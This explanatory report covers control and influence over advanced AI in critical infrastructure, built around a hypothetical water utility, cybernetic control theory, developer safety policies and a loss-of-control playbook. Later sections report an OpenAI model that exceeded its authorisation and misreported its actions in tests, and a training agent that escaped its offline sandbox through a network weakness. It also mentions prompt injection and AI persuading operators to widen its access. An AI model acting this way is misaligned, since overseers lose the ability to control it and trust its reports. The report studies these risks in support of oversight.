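# Influence and control over advanced AI in critical infrastructure

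## What it means for AI to be embedded in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, transport, communications and finance, whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy, health or safety. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the organisations that run these systems have been adding advanced AI to their offices, their maintenance planning and, in a few trials, their control rooms. Grid operators, regulators and equipment suppliers can decide where the AI is used, which systems it can access and whether the service could run without it, although none of them can decide what advanced AI eventually becomes. Their decisions get harder to reverse as more people and machines come to rely on the AI.

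### The infrastructure and the AI

US policy most often cites a definition of critical infrastructure from 2001, just after the 11 September attacks. It covers physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States that the incapacity or destruction" of them would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. This definition is still law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates federal work in this area, lists 16 sectors in *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, including energy, water and wastewater, financial services, and government services. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so federal measures often depend on their willingness to take part.

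The 2001 definition focuses on assets, such as dams, substations and control centres. According to the Congressional Research Service, policy has since moved partly towards functions, so planners ask whether water keeps flowing when a component fails. The focus on functions suits AI better, because a service may be unable to do without an AI system easily even if that system is on no list of vital assets. The AI sector is not designated as critical infrastructure in its own right, and the policy group ARI argues in *The Invisible Backbone* that it therefore lacks the asset mapping and protection standards that its role calls for.

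Advanced AI means general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the agents that companies build on them. An agent is software that uses a model to choose steps towards a goal and then takes them, for example by querying a database or sending a command. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, calls this group "frontier AI" and distinguishes it from narrow AI by its ability to adapt in context, reason across mixed sources of information, use outside tools and support partly or wholly autonomous work.

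After a 2024 workshop with infrastructure companies, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that tools for prediction and anomaly detection had been in use for many years. These tools are narrow AI, meaning that each does one job. One might take vibration readings from a generator and return the probability of a fault, and engineers can test it against maintenance records. A language model, by contrast, accepts almost any text and can return almost any text. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so it can answer the same question differently each time, and its answers can be plausible but false.

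Predictive machine learning and language models also tend to be used in different parts of an industrial network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by nine security agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), places each on the Purdue Model, a standard map of these networks. Operational technology is the equipment and software that runs physical processes. Predictive machine learning is typical at levels 0 to 3, which run from sensors and pump controllers up to the supervision of a whole site. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models to balance loads or hold a safe state. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, the business networks, sometimes on data that the operator has exported from the plant. The agencies add that language models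 "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. Their map includes both established and potential uses, so it is better evidence of what experts expect than of what utilities have installed.

### A water utility and four degrees of embedding

An AI system becomes embedded as other systems, staff and procedures come to rely on it working. In a hypothetical example, a regional water utility serves 300,000 people from one treatment works, and nine pumping stations lift the water into storage tanks on high ground. The tanks must hold enough for steady pressure and firefighting, but water that sits too long goes stale, and electricity costs less at night. For years an engineer has weighed these factors herself and written a daily schedule of which pumps run at which hours, with the help of a demand forecast from a narrow machine-learning model.

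The utility then buys an AI system from a supplier. The system uses a general-purpose model that a developer trained and that runs in a cloud provider's data centre. At first the system reads the forecast, tank levels, power prices and maintenance notes and recommends the next day's schedule, which the engineer checks and types into the control system. A few years later the system sets the schedule itself. This change does not require a better model. The utility has widened the system's permissions (which tools and connections it may use) and has arranged other work around its schedules. Repair crews book their jobs to fit, and the night shift has one fewer engineer.

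The table sorts the stages of such a change by what the AI system does and what it leaves to people.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What people still do | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Answers questions or drafts text on request, away from live equipment | Decide whether to use the answer | Explains why last summer's pumping cost more |
| Decision support | Follows operating data and recommends a specific step | Choose the step and carry it out | Recommends tomorrow's schedule, which the engineer enters |
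| Supervised action | Carries out steps itself | Approve each step, or watch and stop it | Loads the schedule once the engineer approves it |
| Unsupervised action | Carries out steps within its permissions | Set the permissions and check results later | Sets and changes schedules overnight with nobody approving them |

These degrees describe how much authority a system has, but a utility can come to depend on a system before giving it much authority. If nobody at the utility remembers how to write a pump schedule, a system that only recommends schedules is already hard to remove.

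### Documented uses in 2025 and 2026

Advice is the easiest degree of embedding to find. In April 2026 New York's governor announced that AI Pro, an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini model, would expand from a 1,200-person pilot to the state's whole workforce of more than 100,000. Government services are one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The state calls AI Pro a training tool, but Sofi (2026) reports in *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* that pilot users drafted memos, summarised documents and processed agency work with it. Embedding often starts this way, when people use AI for ordinary tasks without thinking of it as a deployment decision.

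The clearest case of AI for decision support is a set of five agents for power and water plants, announced in July 2026 by Emerson (2026), a maker of control systems. One ranks alarms when hundreds arrive together. Another works out why the start-up of a steam turbine has stalled and suggests a correction. The agents run continuously and show their recommendations on operators' existing screens, and Emerson says the operators "always retain command". Its announcement of a phased release does not show how many plants use the agents or how often operators overrule them. A research tool called eGridGPT similarly combines language models with grid simulations to advise control-room staff, according to *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from NLR, a US national laboratory.

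The one good candidate for supervised action is a pilot at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. Power companies must ask CAISO before they take equipment out of service for maintenance, and its staff have to read and coordinate the requests. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of CAISO describe how the pilot applies large language models to this work. The energy software company OATI supplies the system, called Genie. According to OATI's *Under the Hood of CAISOs AI Outage Management Pilot*, Genie divides the job among several agents, which extract the key information from a request and check outage records.

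According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*, OATI met more than 200 CAISO staff and traced how they worked before it trained the system on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. In July 2025, the plan was to test each agent separately for fabricated answers and to roll the system out by the end of the year, but only if it shortened reviews without making them less reliable, according to Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*. It is unclear from public sources whether the rollout happened. Even after a full rollout, the AI would have handled requests and records, while CAISO's operators remained in charge of the grid.

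AI agents can act without supervision in utilities' customer service. In June 2026 Kraken, which sells software to utilities, launched a product called Autonomous Agents. The agents draw on live account, usage and pricing data and resolve customers' problems through a set of approved functions, according to destinationCRM's *Kraken Launches Autonomous Agents for Utilities*. A mistake could produce wrong bills for many households at once, but it would not operate physical equipment such as valves. The article describes a launch, so it does not show how much utilities let the agents do alone in practice.

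As of late 2026, no public source documents a general-purpose model, or an agent built on one, in direct control of pumps, valves, breakers or power flows at a utility. Reports on the Californian pilot, such as Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power*, describe real-time decisions about power flow as a possible later step. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time, but Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes research projects rather than working deployments. In the water sector, agents are only "beginning to deliver" distinct value, according to Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges*.

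*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), says that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and that infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on it for core operations. This can be true even without known cases of direct control, because "AI" in such claims includes the forecasting and fault-detection models that utilities have had for years. The paper's claim is therefore not evidence that language models run the grid.

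The silence also doesn't prove that they do not, since regulators are only now finding out. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. Officials already knew of uses in inspections, outage modelling and customer service, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The commission wants to know whether these uses rely on machine learning or generative models, a distinction that most public claims blur. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reported the same order for the trade press.

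In October Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator for a similar inquiry. The attorney general said that utilities there certainly use AI but that the extent is not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). The petition asks whether AI helps to manage electric, gas and water systems (Keller, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, 2026). Company inventories may miss some AI use. Thapa and colleagues describe "shadow AI", the use of tools that nobody in the organisation has approved or recorded, as when an engineer pastes a fault log into a public chatbot.

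### Who holds which lever

Several parties can change what an AI system does inside a utility, and each can do so at a different point.

- The developer trains the model, updates it, sets the terms of use and can cut off access. In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily disabled its two most advanced models after a US government order, as IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* reports.
- The cloud provider runs the computers on which the model works and controls the connection to them. Pendleton and colleagues point to the concentration of such systems in a handful of very large companies, so one provider's outage or change of terms can reach many operators at once.
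- The equipment supplier decides how AI gets into pumps, controllers and software. Some devices now come with AI inside and may need an internet connection to work. CISA and ASD’s ACSC advise operators to demand details of these features in the contract, along with the power to disable them.
- The operator chooses whether to use AI at all, what to connect it to, who must approve its actions and what happens when it fails. These are the levers closest to the physical service, and a small utility may lack the staff or the bargaining power to use them well.
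- The regulator can demand information and set conditions. New York's commission has begun with information and will use the reports to judge what rules it needs.
- The government can make law, restrict access to a model on security grounds, or set terms as a customer. New York's standard contract clauses bar AI vendors from training on state data and require 90 days' notice before a deployment, although Sofi found no public statement on whether they apply to the state's arrangement with Google.

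State authorities in the United States matter more than they did a few years ago. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security directed federal bodies to pass most of their work on infrastructure risk to the states, according to the Congressional Research Service. State utility commissions may therefore have to make inquiries that a federal agency might once have coordinated.

Control is the ability to bring about a chosen outcome and maintain it despite disturbances. The water utility has control over whether its pumps accept commands from the AI system. Influence is the ability to change how likely or severe an outcome is without being able to choose it. A single utility has at most a little influence over how safe the next generation of models will be.

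### Dependence in both directions

AI depends on the infrastructure it helps to run. Data centres need electricity and telecommunications networks, and many also use water for cooling. The International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, up from 415, according to the policy journal Just Security. That figure covers all computing, not only AI. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey scenario in which AI accounts for around 70 percent of data-centre capacity by 2030.

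The growing load gives grid operators a reason to want better tools, including AI. Pendleton and colleagues note that two-way dependencies also change what a failure looks like, since AI is likely to displace some of the staff who could step in. A planner who treats the AI system as ordinary software and the power supply as a separate matter will miss the case in which they fail together.

The water utility's pumps and the data centre that computes their schedule both run on grid power. Backup generators may keep both going for a while. But a long regional power cut could take down the data centre, or the network link to it, just when the engineer has to work out which of the nine pumping stations can run on the fuel she has left.

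## Sorting what can be decided from what can only be influenced

The water utility's managers can influence, but not decide, the answers to most of the questions they face, such as whether an AI error will cut off the water this winter. The everyday phrase "controlling AI" is too vague to sort these questions.

### What control requires

Cybernetics, the study of how machines, living things and organisations regulate themselves, has a stricter account of control. Its usual example is a thermostat. Someone sets a goal, say 20°C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, the thermostat compares the reading with the goal, and the heating comes on if the room is too cold. Then the sensor takes another reading. Each round corrects the remaining error, so the room stays close to 20°C even though nobody predicted changes in the weather or an open window.

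The open window is a disturbance, which is anything that pushes the outcome away from the goal. A controller has to hold the outcome steady despite it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control similarly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude foregone conclusions, so nobody controls the sunrise, which will happen whether or not anyone makes it a goal. They also exclude luck, so a lottery winner did not control the win.

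A thermostat with a working sensor will still fail in a blizzard if the heater is too weak. In 1956 the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby generalized this as the law of requisite variety. A controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must counter. Suppose the utility's tanks face six kinds of trouble (a burst main, a power cut, a failed pump, a large fire, a faulty sensor and a heatwave), each needing a different response. A controller with four responses will leave at least two unanswered, however fast and accurate it is.

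Chin and colleagues give the example of Klarna, a payments company, which reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for people, but it couldn't handle the full range of problems customers brought. Service in unusual cases then got much worse, and Klarna went back to hiring staff.

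A controller may also have responses it never uses. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do in practice, and only what it will do counts towards Ashby's law. If the engineer at the water utility knows how to write a pump schedule but accepts every schedule the AI system proposes, her knowledge adds nothing to the utility's control.

The last requirement is that when a controller works through others, such as contractors or AI agents, their goals fit its own. This often conflicts with the need for variety. If the utility lets the AI system reschedule pumps freely, the system has more ways to deal with a burst main but also more ways to do something nobody wanted.

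### Which parts are missing for the endgame

The endgame of advanced AI is the lasting state that it leads to, including who or what then makes the decisions that matter. The most obvious thing missing for controlling it is an agreed goal. Chin and colleagues observe that nobody has the authority to set goals for humanity as a whole, and that nobody designed a control loop for pursuing them. What humanity pursues emerges from markets, culture and the work of countless institutions. Without an agreed goal to compare against, nobody can tell from a measurement whether there is an error.

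Experts disagree on what sort of endgame to expect. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort their views into three groups. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control of superintelligence, and that humanity will then die out or permanently lose its power. The replacement doctrine predicts that AI will take over many human tasks without ending or remaking civilisation. So one actor wins the endgame under the first doctrine, no human decides it under the second, and there may be no single endgame to decide under the third.

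Measurement would be weak even if governments agreed on a goal. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, gave an example when it announced changes to its safety policy in February. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

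Corrective action is also missing because no body has authority over every developer, though this could change. Chin and colleagues point to the ozone layer as a case where humanity had a working control loop. Scientists found that emissions of chlorofluorocarbons were thinning the layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals, and the layer has gradually recovered. But those governments had a shared goal and a quantity they could measure, and there is not yet an equivalent of either for advanced AI.

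### Influence at the water utility

Influence over an outcome means being able to change its likelihood or severity. If *p* is the yearly probability of an outage and *s* is the harm it would do, the expected yearly harm is *p* × *s*, and anyone who can change either number has influence over that harm. Control would mean being able to decide whether the outage happens.

At the stage where the utility's AI system sets pump schedules by itself, there might be a 4% chance each year that one of its errors causes an outage. (All figures in this example are invented.) The utility then removes the system's write access, so the system can no longer send commands to the pumps. It can still read tank levels and recommend a schedule, which the engineer enters herself. The yearly chance falls to 1% rather than zero, because she may accept a bad schedule at the end of a long shift.

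If each year's risk is independent, removing write access lowers the chance of at least one such outage in ten years from about 34% (1 − 0.96¹⁰) to about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If each outage lasts 12 hours, the expected loss falls from 0.48 hours of supply a year to 0.12. The utility can also reduce the severity of outages. If staff practise running the pumps by hand, and this shortens each outage to 4 hours, the expected loss falls further to 0.04 hours a year, a twelfth of the original figure.

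The developer will train its next model whether or not one water utility withdraws write access to nine pumping stations. The utility's decision therefore gives it control over one outcome, influence over another and almost no effect on which models get built. Chin and colleagues' definition allows for this, because an organisation can be in control of one goal and not of another.

| Outcome | What the utility has | Reason |
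|---|---|---|
| Whether the AI system can send commands to the pumps | Control | The utility sets the permissions, can test that the pumps refuse a command, and can close the connection again if it reopens |
| Whether an AI error causes an outage this year | Influence | Removing write access lowers the chance from 4% to 1%, but a bad recommendation can still get past the engineer |
| Whether the developer changes the model behind the system | Influence, through the contract | The utility can ask for notice or a right to delay, but the developer makes the change |
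| Which models developers build next | Almost none | The utility is one customer among a great many |
| What advanced AI finally leads to | Almost none on its own | No person or body has a working control loop for this outcome |

The control in the first row has to be maintained, because a software update could restore the system's write access, or a supplier's remote maintenance link could provide another way in. The utility has control only while somebody keeps checking which commands reach the pumps and where they came from.

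Managers can get the sorting wrong in two ways. A manager who thinks AI will soon run everything anyway may leave write access in place, giving up a decision that was hers to make. Another may remove write access and tell the board that the utility has dealt with AI risk, even though a 1% risk remains every year.

### Who comes nearest to deciding the endgame

Developers are the obvious candidates for decider because they build the models. Goldstein argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that AI companies now rival nation-states in their influence on global security, that the US government will probably stay deadlocked for years, and that only the companies can contain the risks they create. He wants the leading developers to form a coalition with common rules for testing and security, though he calls this a long shot that may be impossible. His proposal weakens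 the case for any one developer as the decider, because needing a coalition implies that no developer can contain the risks alone.

Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. In September 2023 the company published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would introduce matching safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment, regardless of what its competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

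Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem, because if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It does promise to stay in line with the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

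Any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use this argument, which is a reason to be wary of it. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge based on a forecast. But if the forecast is right, a pause by one leading developer would leave the outcome to the others.

The policy worked better as a means of influence. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic is judging its own work, although GovAI also describes such frameworks as a foundation for regulation. However, an operator should not treat the policy as a fixed limit, because Anthropic had issued three more versions by 26 May 2026.

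OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows a developer controlling something narrower, namely whether to release its own model. In late September 2026 the company shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help. In internal tests it sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

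Like a thermostat, OpenAI tested the model against a standard, found an error and acted. Outsiders cannot check how strict the standard was. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but public accounts do not identify them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out.

The decision also did little to slow the field. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI gave up an upgrade but kept its place in the market, which may explain why it could act without waiting for its rivals, when Anthropic thought it could no longer promise to. Competition leaves room for a single company to show some restraint, at least when that means giving up one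 product.

The water utility was lucky that OpenAI shelved the model. A model that goes beyond its authorised task is poorly suited to work near pumps, and the utility had no say in whether OpenAI released it.

Governments, unlike developers, can bind every developer in their territory at once. They can also act against particular models, as the US government did with its order to Anthropic in June 2026. But Anthropic complained in February that government action on AI safety had been slow and that the federal debate favoured competitiveness and growth. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested no company could slow down without regulation. Even a strict national law would leave developers abroad free to continue, and Goldstein notes that no concrete international agreement exists.

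A government with leading developers in its territory therefore has the better claim to control in principle, and the developers have the better claim in practice, but neither controls the final outcome. One of them could still gain that control if the dominance doctrine is right. According to that doctrine, AI systems take over AI research, a small lead grows until rivals can never close it, and the leader turns it into military superiority. Amadori and colleagues point out that this assumes the winner can control its own superintelligence, which supporters of the extinction doctrine deny.

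### The argument that people will hand over the keys

If even governments and developers have only influence, an operator's limits on its own AI systems may seem pointless. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the strongest argument for this view. MIRI is trying to persuade humanity to stop before AI becomes too powerful to control. Duncan Sabien wrote the essay for a series whose authors speak for themselves, not for all of MIRI.

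Sabien argues that a superintelligent AI would not need to seize the power grid or the financial system, because people will give it control "willingly and enthusiastically". People connect AI to things because it works. In 2016 Google used AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%, and a gain like that soon becomes the new baseline. The most capable system tends to be connected to the most things. So if a system ever becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, it will probably already run large parts of the economy.

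He next explains why supervision does not last. In his example, two investment firms use equally good AI to choose trades. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows the recommendations without this step. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades each day, so firms that insist on understanding their AI lose to their competitors.

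Taking control back from AI would require many people to agree at the same time. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger to life, and the plan became a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Going back also gets harder as AI improves. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and saved 100 without it, removing the AI means letting 100 more people die each week. According to MIRI's essay, a shutdown therefore remains physically possible throughout, but no one should ever expect it to happen.

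Some later events fit this account. New York decided to extend its AI assistant to the whole state workforce, and Anthropic's revised policy is based on the same fear of losing to less careful rivals. In control rooms, though, people have so far been slower to let AI take over, and there is no documented case of a general-purpose model running pumps or breakers directly.

The example of the two firms also fits water supply less well than trading. Households can rarely choose their water company, so a utility that checks every schedule will not lose customers to one that checks none. It may still face pressure from its budget, a shortage of engineers or a regulator that compares its costs with a neighbour's. This pressure acts more slowly than competition, and a regulator can remove some of it by allowing the utility to recover the cost of supervision.

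Sabien's case about shutdowns is stronger, but it depends on people disagreeing about the threat. He accepts that people might act together against a danger they all believed in, but doubts that they would come to agree on one despite organised opposition. The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals shows that people sometimes do reach agreement despite such opposition.

### Two replies, and a more capable AI

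The utility would have good reason to remove write access even if it accepted Sabien's whole argument. Cutting the ten-year chance of an outage from 34% to 10% is worthwhile if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and also in the years before something much worse happens. Chin and colleagues argue that the realistic aim is to make failures recoverable, since no complex system can avoid all failures. For example, a bad pump schedule is recoverable if an engineer can spot it and write another.

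A more ambitious reply is that many small decisions may add up to part of the endgame, which includes who makes the decisions that matter, such as those about water, power and payments. If a thousand utilities keep people in charge of their pumps, they have settled a small piece of the lasting state themselves. Such decisions could accumulate in the same way as the decisions to delegate that Chin and colleagues describe. In their account, humanity slowly loses control through many local and often sensible decisions to delegate, an idea that other researchers call gradual disempowerment.

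The combined effect of the thousand decisions may be smaller than it looks because they are not independent. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for businesses that connect their software to language models. If most of the thousand utilities rely on the same few models, a change by one developer could affect hundreds of them at once. The utilities' limits also have to last to affect the endgame, so removing write access this year adds nothing if a utility restores it after the next budget cut.

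If AI becomes far more capable than its overseers, the second reply mostly fails, because the AI system itself becomes a source of disturbances. By Ashby's law, its overseers then need at least as many responses as it has ways round their limits. An incident at OpenAI shows the problem on a small scale. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training, a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, was supposed to work offline but exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. The measurement worked, but the correction came late. A much more capable system might also avoid the measurement, perhaps by reporting its own actions inaccurately, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

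Small decisions could still affect the final outcome in that case, but only if people made them early enough to keep such a system from being built or connected.

The first reply still holds, but less strongly. The utility keeps the benefit of the outages it has already prevented, and a missing connection still blocks ordinary mistakes. But the 1% figure depends on the engineer usually recognising a bad schedule, and she may be unable to do so when the system plans far better than she does. A pump with no network link is a firmer limit than a software setting, but there is still a person beside it, and a far more capable system might only need to convince her to turn the valve herself. Chin and colleagues describe controlled debates in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, was already more persuasive than human opponents once it had basic facts about the person it was arguing with.

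## Setting the limits of a deployment

A boundary is an enforceable limit on where an AI system is used, what it can reach or what it may do. The water utility set one when it removed the system's write access to the pumps. If managers add boundaries only when something worries them, they will miss the connections nobody has considered. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a fixed order for setting boundaries in their *Loss of Control Playbook*. The operator first examines what the AI system is used for and where, then which tools it can reach, and then what it may do with them.

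### The use and the setting

The deployment context is the job an AI system does and the setting in which it runs. An army might use AI only to transliterate archive documents, or in a targeting system. Both settings are military, but Stix and colleagues class only the targeting system as high-stakes. The water utility could likewise let a language model summarise board papers without risking anyone's supply.

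A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe harm and would be likely to spread because the setting is complex and leaves little time to respond. A malfunction need not be more likely there than elsewhere. The playbook's main examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. The playbook rejects a few deployments whatever their benefits, such as giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons.

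Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of different scenarios to compare their severity. In one, AI systems that manage energy cause long blackouts and then block human intervention. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5 to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the United States would go unmet for three months, which is roughly 82 to 246 million megawatt-hours. At a loss of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, the cost would be between $0.8 trillion and $3.7 trillion. Because these inputs are assumptions, the result is a rough guide to scale, not a forecast.

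A 12-hour water outage for 300,000 people would fall far short of that. The playbook calls a small failure that people can easily contain a "deviation", and its method is meant for much larger events. The method is still useful to a utility because the utility cannot tell from its own records how many others depend on the same model.

The next task is to trace how a failure could spread through other AI systems, ordinary equipment and people's work. Stix and colleagues recommend threat modelling, which means writing down step by step how things could go wrong, and red teaming, in which a team tries to make them go wrong. At the water utility, a bad schedule might leave a tank low at six in the morning, just after a repair crew that planned its work around the schedule has taken the standby pump apart. If a warehouse then caught fire, firefighters might not have enough water.

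Other cascades spread beyond the utility. Suppose the supplier has sold the same system to forty utilities, and every copy starts the pumps the minute cheap-rate electricity begins. The grid operator would see a sudden jump in demand that no utility had included in its threat model. A supplier or regulator is better placed than a single utility to look for such failures.

### Tools before permissions

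Affordances are the tools, connections and resources through which an AI system can affect the world, such as internet access or an email account. Permissions determine which of these the system may use, and how. For example, a system may have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts. If it had permission to publish but no access to the site, it could not publish.

The operator removes every affordance that the task does not need. For each one that remains, the operator lists every action it makes possible, including those that nobody intends, and uses permissions to rule out as many of the harmful ones as possible. Permissions follow the principle of least privilege, an established rule in computer security that a program gets only the access its job requires. They also affect oversight, because an agent with permission to run any code on a machine can do things that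 its users never see.

Stix and colleagues consider an assistant that summarises and answers email. The initial proposal gives it access to the mail system, the user's calendar and files, and the internet, with permission to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments. They question internet access, because the user can supply any facts the assistant needs. They also question permission to delete messages, because archiving clears an inbox just as well and the user can undo it.

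The deployers then narrow the access that remains. An assistant that can read every file could attach any of them to a message, so they might limit it to one folder that only the user can add files to, or require approval for each message it sends. Its calendar view could show when the user is busy but not why. They could also limit the assistant to the current email thread, although this would make it less useful.

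The example deliberately leaves out attackers, but a utility has to consider them. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody could hide instructions in a maintenance note, and the model might follow them as if they came from the engineer. The playbook does cover the risk that a more advanced system might get around the limits by persuading a poorly informed user to grant it more access.

A permission granted at the end of this process can turn a low-stakes context into a high-stakes one, as when an operator connects a tool for summarising maintenance notes to the pumps. The operator then has to start again by reassessing the context. Stix and colleagues also propose repeating the whole process at set intervals.

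### Why the method works from outside the model

Stix and colleagues think it would be ideal to start by asking whether the model has dangerous abilities or goals, but they argue that nobody can yet turn the answers into usable rules. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) would lead to a loss of control.

The playbook compares two influential texts. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, lists abilities such as persuasion, offensive hacking and scheming. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes behaviours such as seeking power and resisting changes to goals. Even where the lists overlap, researchers disagree about details such as whether a model would need to be able to copy itself.

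AI developers have not agreed on thresholds either. In 2025 Anthropic defined one level of AI research ability by whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind defined a similar level by how much a model had already accelerated AI progress. Abilities that are each below their own threshold might also be dangerous in combination.

A list of dangerous capabilities is most useful to developers, who can test and retrain the model. The playbook's approach suits operators better, since they decide what to connect. They still have to consider the model, because the checklist covers what behaviour an affordance would unlock given the system's capabilities, and that may change when the developer updates the model. A careful operator would assume that the system can do more than it has shown so far.

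Stix and colleagues identify two long-term weaknesses of the method. It cannot remove the pressure to loosen limits, because every limit makes the system less useful and that loss grows as AI improves. It also cannot guarantee that a far more advanced system will stay within the limits.

The paper therefore predicts that society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has enough ability and access to cause a disaster if it malfunctions. The malfunction could be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, or an ordinary fault. The paper describes it as highly likely that society will eventually face a loss of control after that, because each deployment adds another chance of one.

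This conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of disaster is a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. The authors do not estimate the risk. They accept that layers of safeguards could hold off a disaster indefinitely, so their argument is a stronger case for improving the safeguards every year than for the claim that disaster is inevitable.

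### Four modes of oversight

The playbook tells operators to weigh the benefits of a permission against the loss of oversight, but it does not match levels of oversight to particular jobs. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches them using four modes. The water utility examples in the last column are additions to the paper's scheme.

| Mode | What people do | Work it suits | At the water utility |
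|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Set safety limits beforehand and take no part in routine decisions | Tasks too fast for people, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds | Stopping a pump when its vibration suddenly rises |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation | Keeping a running list of which pumps to inspect |
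| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service, and other decisions where an error does major harm | Refilling pipes after a burst main |
| Human in command | Set the goals, the limits and the rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery | Deciding which districts get water first in a long power cut |

If the engineer is called away from her desk, a system with a human on the loop carries on without her, while a system with a human in the loop waits. Waiting is safer if the next step is to refill a damaged pipe, but it could be worse if a tank is about to run dry.

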